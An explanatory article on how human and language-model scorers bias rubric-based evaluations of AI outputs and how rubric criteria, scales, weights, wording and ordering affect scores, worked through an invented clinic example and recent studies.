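# Scorer bias and rubric design in the evaluation of AI outputs

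## What a rubric score is and how it can be wrong

Rubric scoring measures the quality of work that has no single right answer, such as a reply to a patient's question, a summary of a news article or a legal argument. A computer can't check such work against an answer key, as it can with arithmetic, so someone has to read it, compare it with a rubric (a written description of good work) and give it a score. AI developers rely on these scores to choose between systems or decide whether one is good enough to release.

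A scored evaluation tests a system, meaning an AI model or product, on a task, such as a set of questions. Each response from the system is an output. The rubric is the written guide to scoring. It lists the criteria, which are the qualities or requirements to be judged separately, describes the levels of each criterion, and sometimes gives each one a weight. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints a rubric that OpenAI gave to people scoring news summaries. It has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. A summary can get a 7 for accuracy only if it contains no false statements and no misleading implications.

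The scorer is the person or language model that assigns the score. A language model in this role is a model grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge" or "autograder". Most scorers also write scorer notes, which include everything they record about an output. The justification is the part of the notes that gives reasons for the score.

The practice is much older than AI. Equally knowledgeable readers have long given the same essay very different marks. In 1934, British researchers tested a remedy by pooling ten teachers' marks for each essay, and from 1939 Devon had four teachers mark each script in its school examinations. Psychologists who studied supervisors' ratings of employees found similar problems. Together, the two fields identified a range of rater errors, including severity, drift over time and the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the marks for separate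 qualities. Researchers began using language models as scorers on a large scale in 2023. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that they first did so to replace human annotators. The rater errors found in humans also occur in language models.

### Severity, leaning and noise

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

score = quality + severity + leaning + noise

Quality is what the evaluator wants to measure. Severity is the scorer's general habit of marking low or high, here a negative number for a harsh scorer and a positive one for a lenient scorer. It is a uniform bias, an error of the same size for every system. Leaning is whatever the scorer adds or takes away for one particular system on top of that, which makes it a differential bias, an error that differs between systems. Noise is the chance variation that remains. (The model takes for granted that the rubric describes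 the right thing. A flawless scorer would still produce misleading scores for medical advice from a rubric with no criterion for safety.)

Suppose a clinic is choosing between System A and System B. Both answer the same 40 health questions, and a scorer marks each answer from 1 to 10. The clinic will accept a system only if its average is at least 7. System A's answers are really worth 7.6 on average and System B's 7.2, so both should pass and the clinic should choose A. But the scorer's bias takes 0.8 points off both averages and adds 0.6 points to System B's.

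| Invented example | Quality | Severity | Average with severity only | Leaning | Average with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 7.6 | −0.8 | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| System B | 7.2 | −0.8 | 6.4 | +0.6 | 7.0 |

With severity alone, A is still 0.4 points ahead, but both systems now fail. When the leaning is added, B scores higher than A, and B, the worse system, is the only one that passes. How much a bias matters therefore depends on how the score is used. A clinic that only wants to know which system is better can use a harsh scorer, provided the scorer is equally harsh to both.

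Using more questions would not fix the clinic's problem. Suppose that noise gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 40 questions, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.34, so a lead of 0.2 for System B could easily be luck. With 4,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.03, so the same expected lead of 0.2 looks like a firm result even though it is still in the wrong direction.

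Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive this in general form. They write each score as the sum of the system's mean, an effect for the question, variation between outputs to the same question, a fixed offset for the grader, and residual noise. For n questions, m outputs per question and K graders drawn from a pool of T, the variance of the system's average score is

σ²(question)/n + σ²(output)/(nm) + σ²(noise)/(nmK) + [σ²(grader)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1)

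The number of questions divides each of the first three terms but not the grader term, which shrinks only as K grows and reaches zero when every grader in the pool takes part.

Zhu and colleagues then had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and grade one another's answers. With one output per question and one grader, differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance in a system's average. Three different models took first place depending on which model graded. Some of this variation may be noise, since the leaders' scores were often within a few tenths of a point of each other. Noise is a less likely explanation for the results of Qwen 2.5 7B, which four graders put last but whose own grades tied it with Gemini 3 Flash for first place, at 8.02 each. A difference in severity can't explain this, because it shifts every system's score alike.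 Qwen didn't necessarily favour itself, though. Its grades for all five systems fell between 7.87 and 8.02, and a grader that barely distinguishes between systems raises the weakest one relative to the others. Either way, the error is differential. Zhu and colleagues use the average of the five graders as their reference, so their method counts any bias that all five share as quality.

Graders can differ greatly in severity alone. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model graders scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On four sets of English essays, the model graders' spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The maximum spread over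 11 graders will naturally exceed the gap between two people, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services with no record of who gave them, so they are an uncertain baseline, but the 219-point spread does not depend on them.

In Sunkavalli's data, the effect on a pass mark is similar to that in the invented clinic, but worse. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all essays in the set passed on the human marks but failed under Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model. Asking the same model again did not help, because the scores were consistent but wrong. Nine of the 12 graders would largely reproduce the score they gave in a single call, yet on three of the four English sets even the best grader's error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters.

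Uniform bias is harmless in a ranking only if the same scorers score every system. If a harsh reader marks all of System A's answers and a lenient reader marks all of System B's, the difference in severity distorts the comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked for such effects in OpenAI's summary data, where 15 people had scored the work of 19 summarisers. On raw averages, a model called T5 came first. After a statistical adjustment for each rater's severity and tendency to stay near the middle of the scale, two models that had learned from human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written reference summaries. This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. A joint adjustment could not be estimated, so they adjusted each summariser's scores separately, which makes the adjusted scores harder to compare across summarisers. They call the result a proof of concept.

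Their adjustment uses the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989 and which does the same job as the simple model for scores that come in ordered levels:

log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the scorer and τ the difficulty of the step from one level to the next. Because the model uses the odds of each step, it does not assume that the distance from a 3 to a 4 equals the distance from a 4 to a 5. Researchers now also fit the model to scores given by language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human raters of summaries and to model graders. The standard form has no term for a scorer's leaning toward particular subjects. It assumes that each scorer is equally severe with everybody, which *Dynamic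 Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic where a rater's bias differs from one subject to another.

A grader's severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On two of the four English essay sets, Sunkavalli found every model grader harsher toward strong essays than toward weak ones, while a third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. Errors in pass/fail grading can similarly narrow the gap between strong and weak systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* plots the case of a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. With that grader, a system that is right 20% of the time would score 42% (0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 80), and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The systems stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to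 42.

### Agreement between scorers, and correctness

Nobody can observe the quality term directly, so evaluators check a scorer by comparing its scores with someone else's, usually a human expert's, and report how closely the two sets agree.

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two scorers give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two scorers who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

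kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two scorers would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose that two scorers each judge 100 outputs:

| | Second scorer passes | Second scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
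| First scorer passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| First scorer fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose two scorers grade the same 100 outputs, one passing 90 and the other 85, and they agree on 85 outputs. Raw agreement is 85%. By chance, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of outputs and both fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for a total chance agreement of 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. This low figure reflects real disagreement about failures, since both scorers failed only five of the 20 outputs that at least one of them failed. If each scorer had passed half of the outputs, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

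Raw agreement can be well above kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which only 10% of outputs meet a criterion, so a grader that always answers "unmet" reaches 90% raw agreement with a kappa of exactly zero. But when nearly all outputs deserve the same verdict, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can reduce kappa to about zero. A low kappa on such a sample is therefore weak evidence against a scorer.

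Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their rank order. Both can be high even when the scores don't match. If one scorer gives four answers 5, 7, 8 and 9 and another gives them 4, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1.0 although the second scorer is a point lower every time. Sunkavalli's 12 graders could therefore all correlate with the human marks at between .47 and .56 and still be up to 219 points apart.

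In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds patient histories from mental health records, a model grader counted the errors in each summary and a human annotator checked the count. The two sets of counts ranked the summaries similarly (Spearman's correlation was 0.768), but the counts themselves agreed poorly (Lin's concordance coefficient was 0.103). The grader counted 4.3 errors too many per summary on average, partly because of a single summary where it counted 100 errors and the annotator confirmed five. The grader could be used to find the worst summaries, but not to measure how many errors each one contains.

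It makes sense, then, to report several statistics, as long as they measure different things. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports correlations along with the average size of the grader's error in points and kappa at the pass mark, since a grader can correlate well with examiners overall and still disagree with them about who passes. But Rao and Callison-Burch show that for pass/fail verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal. In the worked example above, all three are 0.33, and kappa is slightly lower because one scorer passes 90 outputs and the other 85.

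None of these statistics measures correctness. Suppose the invented clinic hires a second scorer with the same severity as the first and the same bias toward System B. The two will agree closely, and both will recommend the wrong system. Scorers can also agree when the scale itself is faulty. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech on ten survey items. The models agreed well on the item about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient for any number of raters), but the fitted steps between that item's answer levels were in the wrong order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate more of what the item was supposed to measure.

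Disagreement does not prove error either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines items for which a rater might reasonably accept more than one rating. The usual procedure makes each rater choose only one, then merges the choices into a single "gold" label. If doctors disagree about whether an answer about back pain is "complete", both sides may have read the criterion correctly, and a model grader whose rating matches the minority's is not necessarily wrong.

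## Choosing the criteria, levels and weights

One of the invented clinic's 40 questions asks whether a patient can safely take two particular medicines together. A doctor reading the answers might check whether each one is correct about the interaction, states the maximum dose and says when to seek care, and whether it invents a fact. To turn this list into a rubric, the clinic has to decide how many scores to give, what levels to use and how much each criterion should count.

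### One overall score or several criteria

A scorer using a holistic rubric gives the whole output a single score, while one using an analytic rubric judges each quality separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal statement that is either true or false of the output. The doctor's list is close to an atomic rubric.

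*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source tool for rubric scoring and argues for judging each criterion separately. This reduces the risk of a halo effect and lets the evaluator see which criteria produce unreliable verdicts and which ones a system keeps failing. However, the evaluator must pay for more verdicts and decide how to combine them. An overall score avoids this and lets an expert take account of something that nobody thought to list.

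In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a judgment into simpler ones brings model graders closer to people. They used student essays and outputs from an instruction-following benchmark, which people had already scored both with a single overall judgment and with several simpler ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored them in the same two ways. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two scorers put every pair of outputs in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

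On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed better with human scores (a tau of 0.536) than its yes/no verdicts on separate requirements did (0.464, or 0.167 when it gave all the verdicts in one call). The comparison is imperfect because the overall scores have five levels, while the others come from yes/no answers. Results on essays were mixed. For one essay task, the overall rubric combined several complicated decisions, and four of GPT-4o's five criterion scores agreed with people better than its overall score did. For the other two tasks, which had simpler overall rubrics, the overall score agreed with people better than most of the criterion scores did.

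Huynh and colleagues suspect that the method of combining verdicts is partly to blame. The share of "yes" answers gives every requirement equal weight, while a person giving an overall score probably doesn't. The human scores show a similar gap, with a tau of only 0.59 to 0.68 between people's overall marks for the essays and their marks on separate criteria. This is partly because the rubrics did not cover quite the same qualities.

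Splitting a rubric is therefore easier to justify for finding out what is wrong with an output than for raising agreement. The clinic has good reason to split its rubric, because a missing dose and an invented fact need different fixes.

### Yes/no criteria or graded levels

A yes/no verdict suits a criterion like "States the maximum dose" but not "Explains the risk clearly", because most answers are clear to some degree and the verdict discards that information. In return, scorers should agree more often on yes/no criteria.

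The largest measured difference between two-level and three-level grading comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that search the web and write long reports. The study compared model graders' verdicts with those of nine human annotators, using either three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied) or two. It measured agreement by macro F1, which scores each category on missed and false verdicts and averages the scores, with 1 as a perfect match. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing systems any better.

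The rise in agreement is weaker evidence for yes/no criteria than it seems. Sharma and colleagues produced the two-verdict version by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging two categories can only remove disagreements, so agreement was bound to improve somewhat. The result doesn't show how the graders would have answered if they could only say yes or no. The three systems in the test ranked in the same order with either two or three verdicts.

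Rao and Callison-Burch compared yes/no and graded criteria on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. On the single yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, the grader matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time, but was within one level in 85–93% of cases. Yes/no has no clear advantage in kappa. Factual accuracy had a kappa of 0.642, and naturalness, a graded criterion, had 0.719 on a version of kappa that penalises near misses less. These are different statistics, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against drawing a general ranking from one yes/no criterion. It seems better to use yes/no for a quality that is present or absent, and a few levels for one that comes in degrees.

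### One rubric for every task or one for each

A general rubric takes little work to write, and its scores are roughly comparable across questions. A rubric for one question can name the facts that a good answer must contain. For a question about two medicines, a scorer without medical training would find it hard to judge whether an answer is "correct on the interaction" but could easily check whether it "says that the first medicine strengthens the effect of the second".

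Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of work. ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each task. For each task, one person drafted the criteria, a second sent them back for changes until satisfied, and a third made a final independent review, all without a language model. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours for each task. Even so, the "experts" had a strong scientific or technical background and experience in designing tasks, but were not necessarily specialists in the task's subject.

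Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, and 262 of them took part in the project. Its 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations, which is a compromise between a general rubric and a separate one for each question. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 of the physicians gave on these 34 criteria. Each verdict was "met" or "not met", and at least two physicians judged each case.

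Even though experts wrote the criteria, the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed more often, in 25.8% of cases, on criteria about emergency referrals, which resemble the clinic's "says when to seek care" criterion. Better wording would probably not have reduced disagreement much. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts but only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced more disagreement than factual ones, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

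The questions had a clearer effect on disagreement. Where a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as where there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Borgohain and Mariathas note that even missing context explains only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement is specific to the case. Still, the clinic may gain more from stating the patient's current doses in the question than from revising the third criterion again.

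Language models can produce a rubric for each task with less human work. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *ResearchQA* as a set of 21,400 research questions with about 7.5 criteria each. Some criteria come from survey articles by experts and others from a model's own knowledge. Writing these rubrics by hand, at 28 hours a task, would take about 600,000 hours.

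Models write plausible rubrics, but human ones are still better. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had models design criteria and then score with them, in a test called GER-Eval. The criteria were understandable and suited to the task, and each model applied its own consistently. But scoring was less reliable on tasks that depended on factual knowledge, and different models agreed less well with each other. GPT-4o did better than open models such as Llama. The lower reliability on factual tasks is awkward for the medicines question, where the facts matter most.

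*RubricRAG* (2026) gives a likely reason for the gap. Without help, models tended to write generic criteria that left out the details a human author would specify. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions brought its criteria closer to the human ones and made the resulting scores more accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment on 1,147 pairs of outputs in which human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of judgments by an average of 27% over model-written ones. The experimenters deliberately chose hard pairs, so the difference on ordinary outputs may be smaller.

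A model can also make a human-written rubric worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro F1 for two-way verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They suspect that the additions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Consistent with that, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite whole rubrics, told it not to add requirements, and detected no change in agreement with people. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the instruction may not fully explain the different results.

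### Scale points, descriptions and examples

The next decision for a graded criterion is its scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the students' average with the models' average using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, drops when one side scores consistently higher.

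| Scale | All 150 items | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | News summaries (SummEval) | Conversations (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale performed best overall, but only slightly better than 0–100, and not in every case. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Scorers could also give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not how many levels a scorer can tell apart, so it doesn't show that six levels work better than eleven.

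Scores from different scales are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and checked how well they agreed across scales. Average agreement was 0.949 on a toxicity benchmark but 0.740 on MT-Bench. A team that changes its scale halfway through a project should rescore the earlier outputs.

A short scale can still produce fine-grained scores. *RubriX* (2026) describes G-Eval, a scoring method that averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the result is 3.6.

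If a scale has only numbers, each scorer has to decide what a 3 means. Psychologists who studied employee appraisal had the same problem, and in 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall published a remedy, later called the behaviourally anchored rating scale. Experts in the job collect examples of good and bad work and sort them under headings. A second group sorts the examples again without seeing how the first group sorted them, and the designers drop any example that too few people put under the same heading. The experts then rate how good each remaining example is, and the examples on which they roughly agree become the descriptions of the levels.

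For the medicines question, an invented clarity scale might describe a 5 as "a patient could follow the advice without asking anyone", a 3 as "the advice is there, but the patient has to look for it among technical detail", and a 1 as "a patient could not tell what to do". *PersonalPlan* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors for programming, uses the same layout, with concrete behaviour at levels 5, 3 and 1 and the other two levels in between. It calibrated the descriptions in a trial with human annotators, in which kappa was at least 0.65, but that figure doesn't measure how much the descriptions contributed. In employee appraisal, one review concluded that anchored scales may help mainly because the qualities to rate are chosen carefully, and raters who used them could still be too lenient.

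More direct evidence supports adding examples of scored work, though the gains are mostly small. Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, and macro F1 rose by 1 to 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a grader five marked answers from a university chemistry exam. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts becoming correct and 32 becoming wrong.

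Whether examples help also depends on the grader. In Huynh and colleagues' essay tests, GPT-4o agreed better with people on every criterion when it had three scored essays and more context. In one task, its tau for word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama got worse on three of the five criteria. When Huynh and colleagues cut the examples in the overall rubrics from between 10 and 18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell on two tasks and rose on the third. In the two tasks where it fell, the examples came with explanations of their scores, and the explanations may have been more useful than the scores.

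Every description and example also adds text that a model grader usually has to process again for each output. *RubriX* reports that a small model with room for about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) could hold at most 20 level descriptions of 1,500 tokens each. Few rubrics are that long, but a longer rubric takes more computation for each output even when it is well below the limit.

### Reference answers

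An evaluator can show the scorer a model answer instead of describing good work. *BenGER* gives the grader the legal problem, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. The grader then scores ten qualities, from the correctness of the result to the use of legal terms, for a maximum total of 100 points. Because it can compare the two solutions, the grader does not have to work out the law unaided.

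Li and colleagues found that models and people agreed least on news summaries, conversations and questions about common misconceptions, which they describe as hard to score without further context or a reference. This hints that providing either could help, but they did not test whether doing so would have improved agreement.

A reference answer works best when good answers resemble one another. On an open question, a scorer may mark down a sound answer because its approach differs from the reference's. Sharma and colleagues avoided references partly because good ones exist mainly for academic and professional tasks, and they consider model-written references circular. For the medicines question, the clinic can put the essential facts from a reference into the criteria. The scorer then has the correct interaction but no reason to expect the reference's wording or order.

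### Weights and penalties

The clinic now gives each of its four yes/no criteria a weight. The last one is a penalty, so a "yes" takes points away.

| Criterion (invented example) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct on the interaction | +5 |
| States the maximum dose | +3 |
| Says when to seek care | +2 |
| Invents a fact | −4 |

The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the output meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

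score = (sum of weights met) / (sum of positive weights)

An answer that describes the interaction correctly and says when to seek care, but also invents a fact, scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.30. Without the invented fact, it would score 0.70.

Sharma and colleagues use this formula with weights from −5 to +5 and count a partially satisfied criterion at half its weight. Rao and Callison-Burch also use it, but set any result below 0 to 0. This gives scores a simpler range but loses some information. An answer that meets none of the clinic's positive criteria scores 0 whether or not it also invents a fact, although an invented fact makes the answer more dangerous.

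The size of a penalty can decide which system wins. Suppose each of the clinic's 40 rubrics has ten positive points and the same penalty for inventing a fact, and no answer's total falls below 0. Before penalties, System A averages 0.80 and System B averages 0.74. System A invents a fact in 10 of its 40 answers, and System B does so in 2.

| Penalty (invented example) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
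| None | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The two systems tie at a penalty of −3. The outputs and the scorer's verdicts are the same in every row, so more accurate scoring couldn't determine which penalty to use. The clinic has to decide how much harm an invented fact does compared with a missing dose, and it should decide before it knows which system the answer will favour.

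Adding up points also lets minor merits make up for a serious failure. An answer that gets the interaction wrong but includes the maximum dose and when to seek care scores 0.50, more than the 0.30 in the first example. To address this, Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory and report failures on them separately. They note that a total of 60% might reflect a dangerous gap in the essentials or only a lack of polish. The clinic could go further and reject any answer that fails on the interaction, whatever its total.

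If experts have given both overall marks and verdicts on each criterion, an evaluator can estimate the weights they used. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for the chemistry exam, where the data included the teaching assistants' marks but not the weights. They fitted the total marks to the verdicts, and for three of the four questions the estimated weights accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks. Such a close fit is likely only where the markers were adding up points.

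### Testing a draft on a few outputs

Trying the rubric on a small set of outputs can expose many of its faults before they affect the main evaluation. The clinic might take five answers from each system, add two that a doctor has deliberately made bad, and have two people score all 12 independently. It should leave these answers out of the final comparison, since it will have adjusted the rubric to fit them.

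Criteria that every answer passes are worth checking first. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model grader gave every system nearly full marks for qualities such as inclusivity, so those criteria barely separated the systems. If even the two bad answers pass, the criterion is probably too vague. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a related warning sign. A simple predictor of model graders' verdicts did better than chance when given only the text of a criterion, without the output. Some of this predictability is harmless, because some criteria really are easier to meet. A safety requirement that nearly every system meets may also be worth keeping as a check, though it won't help the clinic choose between the two.

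The clinic should also look for disagreements between its scorers. Suppose its two scorers differ on "invents a fact" for three of the 12 answers. One counts an outdated dose limit as invented, and the other counts only claims with no source at all. The clinic can settle this by rewriting the criterion as "makes a claim about either medicine that the current product information contradicts or does not support". It should then try the new wording on fresh answers.

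Agreement among model graders is not enough to show that a repair worked. Han and Kim had five model graders apply rubrics from three datasets, identified the clauses they disagreed on most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those clauses. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders rose by 0.069. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced almost none of this gain, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and on the other two datasets, one of them from HealthBench, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim had deliberately kept human labels out of the repair. The clinic's doctor should therefore score the trial answers too, and where both scorers differ from the doctor, the criterion needs another revision even if the scorers agree with each other.

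The trial can also test the weights. The doctor can rank the 12 answers without using the rubric, and the clinic can compare that ranking with the calculated scores. If the doctor ranks the answer with the wrong interaction last and the formula puts it in the middle, the clinic needs a larger weight or a mandatory criterion. Once the ranking from the scores looks right, the clinic should score the 40 questions without changing the wording or weights again.

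## How a rubric's wording, numbering and order move scores

A model grader receives the rubric as text in its prompt, along with the question and the output. That text is its only guide to what the rubric's author meant, so any change to it can change the score, even one a human reader would call cosmetic. The invented clinic could list its clarity levels from 5 down to 1, label them A to E, or replace "clear" with "easy to understand" without changing the judgment it asks for. Researchers have tested each kind of change by having a grader score the same outputs under both versions of the rubric.

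### The order of levels and criteria

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five model graders score answers from four benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 5, first with a rubric that listed the levels from 1 to 5 and then with one that listed them from 5 to 1. Reversing the order changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and 32–46% of those from Qwen3-8B, the smallest grader. The changes were usually small. On BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four, the scores that GPT-4o changed moved by 1.2 points on average, and its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584.

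One possible cause is that the grader treats the levels as a multiple-choice question and favours certain places in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open-weight graders and ten orders of a five-level scale. They started with 1-2-3-4-5 and its reverse, and rotated each so that every level appeared in every place exactly twice. If an answer deserves a 4, a grader that follows only the descriptions will choose the 4 in all ten orders, and so will choose each place 20% of the time.

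No single order of scores in a rubric is safest for every grader, because models favor different positions in the list. When scoring news summaries from the SummEval benchmark, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5% of the time, which makes it lenient if the list ends with 5 and harsh if it ends with 1. GPT-OSS-20B instead chose the first score more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

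The number of levels also affects the preference. For five of the six graders, the preference was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine. A yes/no criterion still has this problem because one of its two options has to come first.

The order of the criteria has a separate effect on scores when a grader scores several in one call. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria without changing the scales and found a detectable effect in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion varied by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, depending on where that criterion appeared in the list.

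Reordering a rubric's score levels can change which output wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their average score over ten orders of the levels and once by scoring them ten times in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. It differed on 21–38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since answers will often get the same whole-number score in one order but rarely the same average over ten.

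### Level labels and the reference answer's score

Li, Dou and colleagues also kept the usual order but replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. GPT-4o changed 18–20% of its scores with letters and 16–23% with Roman numerals. Qwen3-32B showed the largest effect, changing 52% of its MT-Bench scores with Roman numerals. Yet its rank correlation with GPT-4.1's scores, the reference for that benchmark, rose from 0.696 to 0.716, so a team that checked only correlation could have missed the change.

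No label was best for every grader. Roman numerals mostly improved GPT-4o's correlations, and letters mostly improved DeepSeek-V3's, but usually by about 0.02 or less. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional labels, but gains this small hardly justify replacing ordinary numbers without first testing the new label on the grader in use.

Adding a reference answer marked as a 5 to the prompt had a larger effect, with the five graders changing 35–49% of the scores they had given without one. Much of that change may be legitimate, because the reference also shows the grader what a good answer contains. On the two benchmarks with human scores, adding the reference generally brought the graders' scores closer to the human ones.

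Reference answers with lower scores caused more problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote an answer for each score from 1 to 4 and checked each other's work. When the prompt included one of these answers with its score, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to that score. This looks like anchoring, a shift toward a number seen beforehand. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text, because a reference marked 2 was also a worse answer than one marked 5. Full-mark references gave the best agreement with people, so they are still the best choice for a clinic that wants only one reference answer.

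### Reversing the scale

A stronger test makes 1 the best score and 5 the worst. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven graders on five benchmarks, without changing the criteria. They then converted the reversed scores back:

converted score = 6 − reversed score

An excellent summary should get a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5. If the grader tends to give high numbers regardless of what they mean, it may give a 4 or 5 both times, and the reversed score will convert to a 2 or 1.

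However, a grader can disagree with itself even when nothing changes. Kim and colleagues set every grader's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to 0, and some still gave different scores to the same outputs when they repeated the identical prompt. Disagreement after reversal therefore mixes the effect of the scale with ordinary instability. To separate them, the researchers scored everything a second time on the normal scale and subtracted:

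effect of reversal = agreement on a plain repeat − agreement after reversal

The results on SummEval show how much this matters.

| Grader | Agreement after reversal | Agreement on a plain repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 81% | 98% | 17 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 82% | 86% | 4 points |
| gpt-4o-mini | 65% | 90% | 25 points |

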